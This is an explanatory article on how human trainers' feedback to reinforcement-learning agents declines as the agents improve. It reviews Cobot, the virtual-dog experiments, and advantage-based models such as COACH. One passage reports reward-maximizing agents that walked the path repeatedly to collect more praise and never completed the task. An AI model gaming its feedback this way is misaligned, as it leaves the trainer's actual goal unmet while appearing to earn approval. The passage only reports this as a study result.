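# Why human trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, and what happens to the learner and to oversight

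## Training an agent with praise and criticism

A person can teach a computer program a task by watching it try and praising or criticising what it does. Suppose the program controls a virtual dog on a grid of squares, and the person wants the dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that stays off the green ones. At first the dog wanders, and the person praises nearly every correct turn and scolds the dog when it steps onto green. By the tenth walk the dog goes round the green squares to the yellow one, and the person has stopped giving feedback because they see nothing left to correct. The program may well keep learning as the dog continues to walk.

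That walk is invented, but the grid resembles one used in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), in which people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. In such a setting, the person is the trainer and the program is the agent. The trainer gives evaluative feedback, a positive or negative signal about what the agent just did, with no instruction on what to do instead. For example, a scolding signals that stepping onto green was bad, but not which of the other moves would have been better.

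Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, survey five other ways people can guide an agent, including one in which a person watches two behaviours and picks the better. Evaluative feedback is appealing because it demands so little skill. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that only an expert can fly a helicopter, even in simulation, and that some robots have too many moving parts for any simple remote control, but that a lay person can often still tell whether the machine is doing well. The trainer has to be able to watch, judge, and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number.

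The trainer also has to keep giving feedback. Feedback decline is a drop during training in how often the trainer gives feedback, how strong it is, or both. Its end point is feedback extinction, when the trainer stops giving feedback although the agent still acts and may still learn. The effect on the agent depends on how it learns, and describing this exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

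### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for the dog, the square it stands on) and takes an action (a move to a neighbouring square). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An untrained dog might go in each of the four directions a quarter of the time, and training changes those probabilities.

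The agent also receives a reward, which is a number, after each step. Normally a programmer writes a reward function, code that calculates this number from what the agent has just done. For a larger version of the dog's grid, MacGlashan and colleagues wrote one that gives +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a square the agent should avoid, and 0 for everything else. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so a step with a reward of 0 may still be good if it leads towards the +5.

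The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones when rewards are added up over time. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 a reward in the far future counts as much as one now. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, note that people who work with coded reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9. They also point out that a γ that looks high can mislead, because it applies per step. One team used 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its value.

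With a discount factor in hand, we can define two kinds of value. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its current policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same sum on the supposition that the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy after that. V is therefore an average of the Qs, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action:

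V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state under its current policy. A positive advantage means the agent would do better to take the action more often.

Suppose the yellow square is worth 10 points, every other step is worth nothing, and γ = 0.9. The dog is at a fork and will make no mistakes after it. If it goes up, it reaches the goal on its third move, and if it goes left, it takes a detour and arrives on its fifth. The reward for going up comes two moves after the first, so Q(fork, up) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The reward for going left comes four moves after the first, so Q(fork, left) = 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. If the dog takes each turn half the time, V(fork) is about 7.33, which gives going up an advantage of about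 +0.77 and going left one of about −0.77. Going left has a negative advantage, even though it still leads to the yellow square, because it is worse than what this dog does on average.

An action's advantage is measured against the policy's average, so it depends on the policy as well as the action. For the same reason, the advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. The correct turn at the fork has a smaller advantage for a dog that already takes it nearly every time. When praise shrinks in the same way, trainers call it diminishing returns.

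When a person does the teaching, nobody needs to write a reward function. Knox and Stone (2009) remove it from the decision process, so the trainer alone determines which behaviour is right. Their 2014 article distinguishes the trainer's task objective from the agent's learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, such as getting the dog to the yellow square, and the agent has no access to it. The agent's designer chooses the learning objective, which is defined over the numbers the trainer sends, for instance to make their discounted sum as large as possible. If the designer guessed wrong about what people mean by those numbers, an agent can do very well by its learning objective and badly by the task objective.

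### How feedback reaches the agent

MacGlashan and colleagues gave the trainers of the virtual dog a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The software converted its position into a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The slider reset to the middle before each response, and the trainer had to respond after every move the dog made.

Other designs let the trainer choose whether to respond. In Knox and Stone's (2014) experiments, the trainer had two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1, and could press either at any time. The experimenters told participants that faster pressing meant stronger feedback but did not tell them the numbers. When MacGlashan and colleagues moved from the grid to a wheeled robot, they used a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, and added up presses that came in quick succession. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning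 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a coarser scale for an agent in the video game Minecraft, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1 at each step, where 0 means no feedback.

The interface affects how a decline in feedback can appear. If trainers must set a slider after each move, a decline can only appear as ratings that drift towards zero, whereas trainers who use keys can stop pressing them. Where the rate of pressing sets the strength of the signal, frequency and strength are hard to separate, because the agent's program treats half as many presses as a signal half as strong.

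Feedback also arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the trainer is reacting to. In a slow task this hardly matters. Knox and Stone (2009) had people train an agent to play Tetris, where it placed less than one piece per second and a trainer could easily judge each placement before the next. The wheeled robot, by contrast, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would make between 6 and 24 further choices before the feedback arrived. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore credited each signal to the choice the robot had made six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier. Knox and Stone (2009) instead divided each signal among recent steps in proportion to the estimated probability that the trainer was reacting to each one, assuming that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. Either method will sometimes assign praise to the wrong action.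 These errors can average out while feedback is plentiful, but they presumably do more damage once signals have become rare.

A reward function written in code avoids these difficulties. It responds immediately at every step and returns the same number for the thousandth correct turn as for the first. Arumugam and colleagues contrast this with a human trainer, who becomes less likely to praise good behaviour once the agent has settled into it. Running the code takes very little computation, whereas each human judgement takes time and attention, and a person may get tired or bored, or decide that the job is done. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off for robots that work alongside people. More feedback is better for training the robot but means more work for the person, which researchers can measure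 as time spent per response or as mental load. Making each response easier does not remove the problem, because a good-or-bad rating is quick to give but carries little information, so the robot needs more of them.

### Two meanings of extinction

The word "extinction" has an older use in psychology, where it means the fading of a behaviour after the consequence that kept it going is removed. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press it less and less once the food stops coming, even if nobody punishes it. *Learning Something from Nothing*, which borrows from dog training to design learning algorithms, states the underlying principle that rewards make the behaviour they follow more frequent and punishments make it less frequent. MacGlashan and colleagues use the word in a related sense when they write of a robot's behaviours being "reinforced or extinguished".

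Feedback extinction, in which the trainer's signals die out, is easy to confuse with behavioural extinction, in which the agent loses what it has learned. In the story of the virtual dog, feedback extinction has plainly taken place by the tenth walk, when the dog's behaviour is as good as it has ever been. The dog may still behave worse by the fiftieth walk, so we need to know under what conditions an agent loses a behaviour because the person who taught it has stopped praising it.

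If someone switches off learning once the trainer is content, the policy can no longer change, and the dog will keep walking the same way. But then the trainer has to announce that training is over, and has to switch learning back on if a fault turns up later or the yellow square moves. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a robot that people could train without separate periods for training and use, so that a trainer could leave the good behaviours alone and step in only where something needed work. This means the agent is still learning while its trainer gives no feedback.

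The effect on such an agent depends on how its program handles steps without feedback and the weaker praise that may come before them. Suppose the dog's program records every silent step as a reward of zero. A correct turn that used to earn +1 now earns nothing, like the lever press of the rat that no longer gets food. If the program skips silent steps instead, the silence doesn't count against the correct turn. When praise weakens, a program that predicted +4 and received +1 might count the +1 either for or against the action. Each of these design choices rests on an assumption about what a trainer's number means, and the algorithms that researchers have most often compared on this point make quite different assumptions.

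Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, treats feedback as reward. For each state and action, it learns how much discounted reward would follow if the agent acted as well as possible from then on. TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced in *TAMER* (2008), treats feedback as the trainer's full judgment of the action just taken, which already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. It learns to predict that judgment so that the agent can pick the action with the highest prediction. COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), which MacGlashan and colleagues designed, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly, in proportion to that estimate.

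## How the decline in feedback has been observed and measured

How much these assumptions matter in practice depends on how people's feedback changes during training. A trainer can give less feedback in several ways, and each needs its own measure.

### The quantities that can fall

The rate of feedback, r, is the share of steps on which the trainer gives any. Its strength, m, is the average size of the signals on those steps, ignoring their sign. The balance, b, is the total strength of the praise minus that of the criticism, divided by the sum of the two. It is +1 for a trainer who only praises and −1 for one who only criticises. We can also measure how long it takes the trainer to quit altogether.

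Researchers often report averages that mix these quantities. If silent steps count as zero, then

average amount of feedback per step = r × m

average reward per step = r × m × b

The average amount of feedback and the average reward can move in opposite directions. Suppose a trainer has one key for praise, worth +1, and one for criticism, worth −1. In the first hundred steps, the trainer gives 40 praises and 30 criticisms, so the average amount of feedback is 0.7 per step and the average reward is 0.1. In a later hundred steps, the agent makes no mistakes and the trainer gives 30 praises and no criticism, so both averages are 0.3. The average reward has tripled, although the trainer is giving less than half as much feedback and less praise.

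The strength of feedback can also fall while its rate stays the same, for example when trainers have to set a slider after every move. One trainer may give feedback at a steady rate until they leave, while another may stay to the end but press the keys less and less often.

### Five months in a chat room

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent that learned from feedback in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat in shared rooms. From May to October 2000, Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could start a topic of conversation, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, start a "roll call" (a word game in which people chime in to agree with a phrase), or stay silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a typed command. Playful gestures such as a hug or a spank also counted, with less weight. Cobot learned a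 separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room.

In those five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. An event is an action that drew some response from a user, so users responded to at most about 5% of Cobot's actions, and most actions drew no response throughout the period.

Cobot's average reward fell, although Isbell and colleagues point out that a rising average is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning. The average amount of feedback, ignoring sign, also fell, so a shift from praise to criticism cannot account for the decline. The same happened for two of the most dedicated trainers, User M and User S.

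The timing of the decline is harder to determine because the published curves are running averages. Each point is the total feedback so far divided by the number of actions so far, so the curves respond slowly to change. If users gave 0.1 units of feedback per action for the first 10,000 actions and 0.02 after that, the running average would be 0.06 after 20,000 actions and about 0.033 after 60,000. It would still be falling even though the feedback rate had been constant for 50,000 actions. Cobot's curves therefore show that users gave more feedback per action early on, but not whether the rate declined over the whole five months or dropped after a few busy weeks.

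Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes change. People in LambdaMOO value novelty, and a feature that excites them at first may later irritate them. The other is that users whose tastes stay the same give less feedback once Cobot behaves as they wish, because they see no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake.

The second explanation is based on Users M and S, who both gave feedback less often over time while Cobot was learning what they liked. For M, Cobot learned to pick roll calls with probability 0.99, so M had almost nothing left to teach. The case of S is less clear, because Cobot learned to pick S's favourite action, social commentary, with probability only 0.38. That is well above the 0.11 of a random choice, but it's not obvious that S would have considered the job done.

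Most of the other users can hardly have stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied. Cobot's policies for the vast majority of users stayed close to random, mainly because these people gave too little feedback for it to detect a preference. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) mention another possible reason when they explain their design in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and they expected users to lose interest quickly unless training had a visible effect. They didn't test this, but it seems to fit the casual users better than satisfaction does.

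### Trainers who leave

Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. User M alone accounts for 594 events, nearly a fifth of the total. When participation is this uneven, average feedback can fall simply because people leave.

Suppose ten trainers each respond to 40% of steps, and then five get bored and quit. The average rate across all ten falls to 20%, even though the other five still respond to 40% of steps.

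Averaging only the trainers who remain can produce the opposite error. Suppose five keen trainers start by responding to 60% of steps and five casual ones to 20%, for an average of 40%. Then the casual trainers quit and the keen ones drop to 50%. The average rises to 50%, although all ten people are giving less feedback than before. To avoid both errors, researchers have to report how many trainers remain at each point and follow the same individuals over time.

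The curves for Users M and S do follow individuals, but only two. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of the same trial, also separates the number of signals from their strength. User M's feedback added up to 607.63 units over 594 events, or about 1.02 per event, and User S's to 105.93 over 69, or about 1.54. S therefore responded less often than M but more strongly on average. These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether either user's signals grew weaker as well as rarer.

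The curves also cover all of Cobot's actions, including those a user was not there to see, and Isbell and colleagues do not mention correcting for the time each user spent in the room. If User M visited less often in September than in June, M's curve would fall even if M responded just as often to the actions M saw. The researchers knew who was present, since they compared Cobot's behaviour with and without M in the room. Measuring feedback per action witnessed would have distinguished a trainer who watched in silence from one who had logged off.

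### When feedback rises

In shorter sessions, feedback doesn't always decline. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal had volunteers train a virtual robot to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. The ratio of feedback to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, although the Cobot result had made them think it reasonable to expect feedback to drop off as people got used to the activity. They suggested that people adjusted their feedback as they worked out how it affected the robot.

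The volunteers also gave more praise than criticism. Most of them did so even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so receiving more praise than criticism is weak evidence that an agent is doing well.

### A dog that improves on schedule

In both of these settings the agent's behaviour depended on the feedback, so different trainers could see quite different learners. Ho, Littman and colleagues removed this difference in a 2015 experiment, reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 37 people to train one virtual dog over eight "game days". The dog had to follow a four-step path to a house on a nine-tile grid without stepping into the garden. Trainers rated each step on the same kind of slider as MacGlashan and colleagues used, marked −1 (shock), −0.5 (scolding), 0 (doing nothing), 0.5 (praise) and 1 (treats).

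The ratings had no effect on the dog because the researchers had fixed its moves in advance, using the same moves for every trainer. The dog blundered about on the first two days. It picked the best move with probability 0.55 on day 3 and 0.9 on days 4 and 5, and made no mistakes on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it started along the path and then looped back through the garden. The trainers seem to have believed that they were teaching the dog. They rated its responsiveness at an average of 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody chose 1.

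Feedback for correct steps fell between day 3 and day 8 but stayed positive. This analysis covers only correct steps, so a drop in scoldings as the dog improved can't hide the fall in praise. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these data in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looking at the three correct steps before the final one into the house. Praise for these steps fell by about 0.034 a day, or 0.17 over five days, which is roughly a third of the distance on the slider between treats and praise. It was still about 0.65 on day 8. Trainers also gave more praise for steps closer to the house.

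The dog had walked perfectly on only two days in the earlier version, so the researchers ran a longer one with 41 people to see whether praise would disappear. This time the dog improved over four days, made no mistakes for the next seven, looped through the garden on day 12, and made errors again on day 13. Praise for the same three steps fell by about 0.047 a day between day 2 and day 12, when it was still about 0.43, a little below the slider's mark for ordinary praise.

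These trainers had to respond before the next step could begin, so the decline can't have come from people quitting partway through. A trainer with nothing more to say could leave the slider at "doing nothing", but could not walk away or stop paying attention to the interface. This limits what we can learn from the experiments about feedback extinction, because we don't know when these trainers would have stopped if they had been free to.

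Some trainers may also have effectively stopped giving feedback, which the averages would not show. In another experiment with the same slider, Ho and colleagues found that 79% of responses lay within 0.05 of one of its five marked points. If people used the slider the same way here, the smooth decline probably comes from individuals switching from treats to praise, or from praise to nothing, at different times. An average of 0.43 could mean that nearly everyone was giving ordinary praise, or that some were still giving treats while more than half gave nothing. In the second case, an agent with a single trainer would more likely than not get no feedback.

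### Time and skill rise together

For most of the shorter experiment, the dog's skill increased along with the time the trainers had spent on the task. Weaker praise on day 6 than on day 3 could be a response to the dog's greater skill or to three more days of using the slider. The trainers did notice how skilled the dog was. They rated its ability after each day, and in the 2019 analysis their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ability that the researchers had programmed. They could therefore have adjusted their praise to the dog's skill, but the correlation doesn't show that they did.

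The seven perfect days in the longer experiment help a little to separate the effect of time from that of skill, because the dog's skill was constant. Ho and colleagues describe the decline in feedback as steady, and if it continued through that week, further improvement can't have caused it. Skill might still have had a delayed effect, since a trainer may need to see several perfect walks before believing that the dog has learned the route. But the published figure of 0.047 a day covers days 2 to 12 together, so it doesn't give the rate for the perfect week alone.

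Day 13 could have been a better test of whether tiredness caused the earlier fall in praise. By then the trainers had been working for the longest time, and the dog was making mistakes again. If praise for correct steps had gone back up, tiredness would seem an unlikely cause. However, the researchers' reported analyses of praise stop at day 12.

The same article has some evidence from agents that did learn from their trainers. In three further experiments, each with 180 people, Ho and colleagues compared algorithms that treat feedback as a signal of whether an action was correct with algorithms that maximize reward. People were much better at teaching the whole task to agents that treated feedback as a signal of correctness. The reward-maximizing agents learned to stay on the path but often failed to enter the house, because they could earn more praise by going back and walking the path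 again. Yet the researchers detected no difference between the algorithms in how praise for the early correct steps changed over the ten days of training.

If trainers give less praise as the agent masters the whole task, we would expect praise to fall faster for the agents that succeeded. The result counts somewhat against that idea, but not against the idea that trainers respond to each step separately. Even the agents that never went into the house had learned to follow the path, so their trainers may have considered the early steps learned and given less praise for them.

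## Praise as a sign of improvement

A dog trainer may praise a correct step less on the sixth day than on the third because the dog now takes that step nearly every time. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Once the agent does the right thing by habit, the action is no longer an improvement, so the trainer praises it less, even if they are as alert as on the first day.

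Feedback of this kind is policy-dependent, meaning that the response to the same action in the same state depends on how the agent has been behaving. Earlier algorithms mostly assumed the opposite. According to Zhang and colleagues, TAMER's designers pictured a trainer who has an ideal policy in mind and rates each action by its value under that policy. The ideal stays the same while the agent learns, so a correct turn should get as much praise on the hundredth walk as on the first. If such a trainer starts to praise less, the reason must be something other than the agent's improvement, such as fatigue.

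*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares some kinds of teaching to the children's game in which one player guides another to a hidden object by calling "warmer" or "cooler". The game illustrates policy-dependent feedback, because the same spot is "warmer" for a player who came from farther away and "cooler" for one who has just walked away from the object.

### How praise shrinks

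Suppose an agent has two actions in some state, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and it takes the good one with probability p. The value of the state is the average, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Subtracting this from the worth of each action gives the two advantages:

A(good) = 1 − p

A(bad) = 0 − p = −p

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, praise for the good action is 1 − p and criticism of the bad one is −p. The agent earns the praise on a fraction p of steps and the criticism on the remaining 1 − p, so the average size of the feedback, ignoring its sign, is

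p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Probability of the good action, p | Praise, 1 − p | Criticism, −p | Average size, 2p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | about 0.02 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, praise for the good action falls to a fiftieth of its initial level, while criticism of the bad action nearly doubles. So as the agent improves, the trainer should praise it less and react more strongly to any remaining errors. A tired trainer would presumably respond less to both, so the response to a late error is a good way to distinguish the two explanations.

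MacGlashan and colleagues give the general argument, which holds for any number of actions, whatever their values. As the probability of one action approaches 1, the average value over all actions approaches the value of that action, so the difference between them goes to zero. The gap in value between the actions only affects how large that difference is at a given probability. At the fork described earlier, where going up was worth 8.1 and going left about 6.56, praise for going up would be 0.77 for a dog that chooses at random, 0.15 for one that goes up 9 times in 10, and about 0.015 for one that goes up 99 times in 100.

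Each criticism gets stronger as the agent improves, but errors become rare fast enough that the total amount of criticism still falls. In a hundred steps at p = 0.9, the trainer gives 90 praises of 0.1 and 10 criticisms of 0.9, which is 9 units of each. At p = 0.99, it is about 1 unit of each. Praise and criticism therefore cancel at every stage of training, so the balance b defined in the last section should stay at zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this cancellation to prove that a variant of COACH converges under this kind of feedback.

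Real trainers don't seem to be so even-handed. Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen volunteers mostly favoured praise from early on. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which some trainers mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while others mainly punished. The advantage therefore explains, at best, part of why a trainer's feedback rises or falls.

Feedback also depends on the interface. A trainer with a slider can give a praise of 0.01, but a trainer with one key for +1 and another for −1 has to decide whether an action deserves a press. Suppose this trainer presses a key only when the advantage is above 0.2 or below −0.2. At p = 0.5 they respond to every step. At p = 0.9 they criticise the 10 errors in every hundred steps and give no feedback on the 90 correct ones, so the rate of feedback falls from 1 to 0.1 and the balance from 0 to −1. Feedback extinction would then occur when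 the errors stop, even though the trainer is still watching.

The formula also allows feedback to rise at first. The average size of feedback is largest at p = 0.5, so it grows as an agent that starts below 0.5 improves toward that point. A dog choosing at random among four directions, only one of which has any value, starts at p = 0.25 with an average size of 0.375. The rise in feedback during the first three quarters of the kitchen training is therefore not evidence against the advantage model, although Thomaz and Breazeal explained it differently.

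With three actions, even the sign of the feedback can change. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, a detour around them 1, and the shortest safe route 2. If the dog nearly always walks through green, the average is close to 0 and the detour has an advantage of about +1. If the dog nearly always takes the shortest safe route, the average is close to 2 and the detour's advantage is about −1. If the dog always takes the detour, its advantage is 0. MacGlashan and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of reversal.

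### The virtual-dog experiment

Participants had to teach the dog to reach the yellow square by the fastest route that avoided green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog went left, then up, then to the yellow square, avoiding green but taking longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

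Each participant watched three walks from the same starting square and rated every step on the slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves beforehand, so the ratings did not affect them. On the first two walks, one group saw bad behaviour, one saw alright behaviour and one saw good behaviour. On the third walk, every group saw alright behaviour, so the dog improved for the first group, stayed steady for the second and got worse for the third. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third walk, when every group saw the dog make the same move from the same square and only its past behaviour differed.

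A trainer with a fixed standard would give that step the same rating in every group. If feedback equals the advantage, the rating should be positive for the improving dog, zero for the steady one and negative for the degrading one.

| Group | First two walks | Sign of the advantage | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving | bad | positive | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
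| Steady | alright | zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | good | negative | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

The researchers tested each group's ratings against zero with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Ratings leaned positive for the improving dog (Z = 1.71, one-sided, p < 0.05, where p is now the usual significance level) and negative for both the steady dog (Z = −3.15, two-sided, p < 0.01) and the degrading dog (Z = −2.33, one-sided, p < 0.05). A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares all the groups at once, found a difference among them (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably.

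So people tended to praise a move from a dog that used to be bad, and to scold the same move from a dog that used to be alright or good. Neither a fixed standard nor fatigue can explain that difference, since all the participants had seen the same number of walks. MacGlashan and colleagues designed the experiment this way because they knew that fatigue could explain earlier reports of trainers tapering their feedback equally well.

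The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that the improving dog earned praise. The researchers had planned a one-sided test for that group, which is reasonable when the hypothesis gives a direction, but a Z of 1.71 would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The mean is also well below the median, so a minority of participants probably scolded even the improving dog.

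It's also unclear how much of the effect came from watching the dog and how much from the description participants had read beforehand. Someone who has just read that their dog is bad may be pleased with any step that avoids the green squares. This hardly affects the claim that feedback depends on what the trainer believes about the agent's policy, but it matters more for longer training, where trainers get no description and have to work out the policy from the agent's behaviour.

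### Where the advantage fails to fit

The steady dog is the main difficulty for the advantage model. As far as its trainers could tell, it always took the detour, so its first step was exactly as good as its average behaviour and the advantage was zero. Yet they gave it a clearly negative rating, the furthest from zero of the three groups. Under the model, the degrading dog should have received the harshest rating, because its step was worse than its usual behaviour. Its mean rating was milder than the steady dog's, although the difference could be due to chance.

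A fixed standard explains these two groups better. The participants wanted the shortest safe route, and the dog's move to the left was not on it, so a trainer who compares each step with that route would scold both dogs equally. But that trainer would also have scolded the improving dog, so neither rule alone accounts for all three groups.

One rule that would fit is that trainers praise behavior that meets a standard set a little above the agent's current level, but never above the target. A bad dog might meet this standard by taking a detour around the green squares, but an alright or good dog would have to take the shortest route. Such a trainer would keep praising a dog that always took the shortest route, because it would always meet the standard. This rule was fitted after the fact to three averages, so it would need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relied on it.

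The trainers' earlier feedback may also have affected their ratings. Those with the steady dog had already had two chances to scold its first step, and the dog had then repeated it. Some may have punished it more harshly because earlier punishment seemed to have no effect, while those with the good dog may have forgiven a first lapse. If so, the ratings depended partly on whether the dog seemed to respond to feedback, which the advantage does not account for.

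Even where the experiment supports policy-dependent feedback, it provides little evidence about feedback decline. Participants had to rate every step, so they could not stop giving feedback, and three short walks left little time for praise to fade. The researchers also compared ratings of a step that was a mild mistake in all three groups, so they did not test whether praise declines for a correct step that the agent has mastered.

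Ho and colleagues tested this in experiments with a dog programmed to improve on a schedule, and their results are mixed. For the dog's programmed skill in the shorter experiment, the two-action formula implies that praise should have dropped from 0.45 on day 3 to 0.1 on day 4 and reached zero by day 6. Praise for the early correct steps did fall, but on day 8, when the dog had nothing left to improve, people still gave about four-fifths as much as on day 3. Rescaling the slider can't remove this discrepancy, because an advantage of zero is zero on any scale.

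The trainers also don't seem to have misjudged the dog. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers can't see an agent's policy directly and have to estimate it by watching, but those in the shorter experiment tracked both the dog's ability and its progress. Their daily judgments of how much it had improved correlated with the change in its programmed behaviour at 0.85 on average. They kept praising the dog even after they noticed that it had stopped improving.

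The last day of that experiment, when the dog looped back through the garden, was a harder test of whether feedback matches advantage. No action can have a positive advantage for an agent that already behaves optimally, so each of the loop's six steps should have earned zero or less, and the total should have been negative. The average total was +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave a positive total. These trainers still rewarded the correct steps in the loop more than they punished the wrong ones.

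In a separate experiment, Ho and colleagues had 39 other people rate the same six moves one at a time, made by different dogs with no shared history. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. The figure was lower for the dog with a history of good behaviour, as we would expect if past performance reduces praise, although those trainers had also spent longer with one dog. Together, the experiments suggest that trainers praise steps for being correct, but praise them less as the dog becomes reliable.

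Ho and colleagues favour an account of this kind, in which teachers use feedback to tell the learner whether an action was correct. They concede that their model could not explain why rewards diminished, and suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. Praise would then shrink because the learner gets less and less information from it. Praise alone is hard to use to distinguish this account from the advantage model. The two differ more over errors, because criticism of the same error must grow as the agent improves under the advantage model, while a signal that means "incorrect" could stay the same.

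### Tapering on purpose

Animal trainers have practical reasons to reduce praise deliberately. MacGlashan and colleagues cite three techniques that trainers learn, taken from Miltenberger's *Behavior Modification* (2011), a textbook of behaviour analysis (the study of how consequences change behaviour). All three require the trainer to keep track of what the animal currently does.

The first is diminishing returns. The second is differential feedback, in which a large improvement earns more than a small one. The third, which MacGlashan and colleagues call policy shaping, is to reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punish it once the animal can do better. Laboratory trainers use a milder version, in which they stop rewarding the imperfect action instead of punishing it. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a button first gives it food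 for moving towards the button, then for touching it, and finally only for pecking it.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that each technique helps the trainer. Diminishing returns save the trainer effort and remove the need for separate periods of training and use. Differential feedback shows the learner which behaviours matter most and how urgent they are. Policy shaping always gives the learner a direction to improve in, even when there are too many possible behaviours to search through. Feedback equal to the advantage follows all three patterns automatically, which is a large part of its appeal as a model.

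One of the researchers used these methods to train the wheeled robot with COACH, giving stronger rewards for larger improvements and withdrawing praise from behaviours that no longer needed it. The robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, including the time to check them. This shows that a trainer who understands the algorithm can taper feedback without spoiling what the robot has learned, but it does little to explain why an untrained person on Mechanical Turk would give less praise.

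Recommending that trainers taper their rewards is also different from claiming that their feedback equals the advantage. A trainer might plan to reward every correct step on Monday, every second one on Tuesday and every fourth on Wednesday. If the animal improves over those three days, the record will look like diminishing returns, even though the trainer was following a schedule rather than responding to the improvement. Ho and colleagues suggested that some of their participants were weaning the dog off rewards, which could describe either kind of trainer. The two could be told apart if the animal stopped improving on Tuesday, because only the trainer with a schedule would keep cutting the rewards.

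### Later evidence

Later papers have often treated the 2017 result as settled. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* states as an observed fact that trainers respond positively to decisions that improve on the agent's recent ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, states that trainers tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence rather than absolute performance. Both cite MacGlashan and colleagues. The review's wording goes further than the experiment allows, because trainers scolded the steady dog for performing exactly as well as before.

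Research on preferences, a different kind of feedback, gives the idea some indirect support. Researchers have usually assumed that when people compare two short stretches of behaviour, they choose the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the alternative that people choose the stretch with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions, and found that regret described their choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) expresses regret as the negative of a sum of optimal advantages, which are advantages calculated for an agent that already behaves optimally. People therefore seem to judge decisions against a benchmark and not just by their outcomes.

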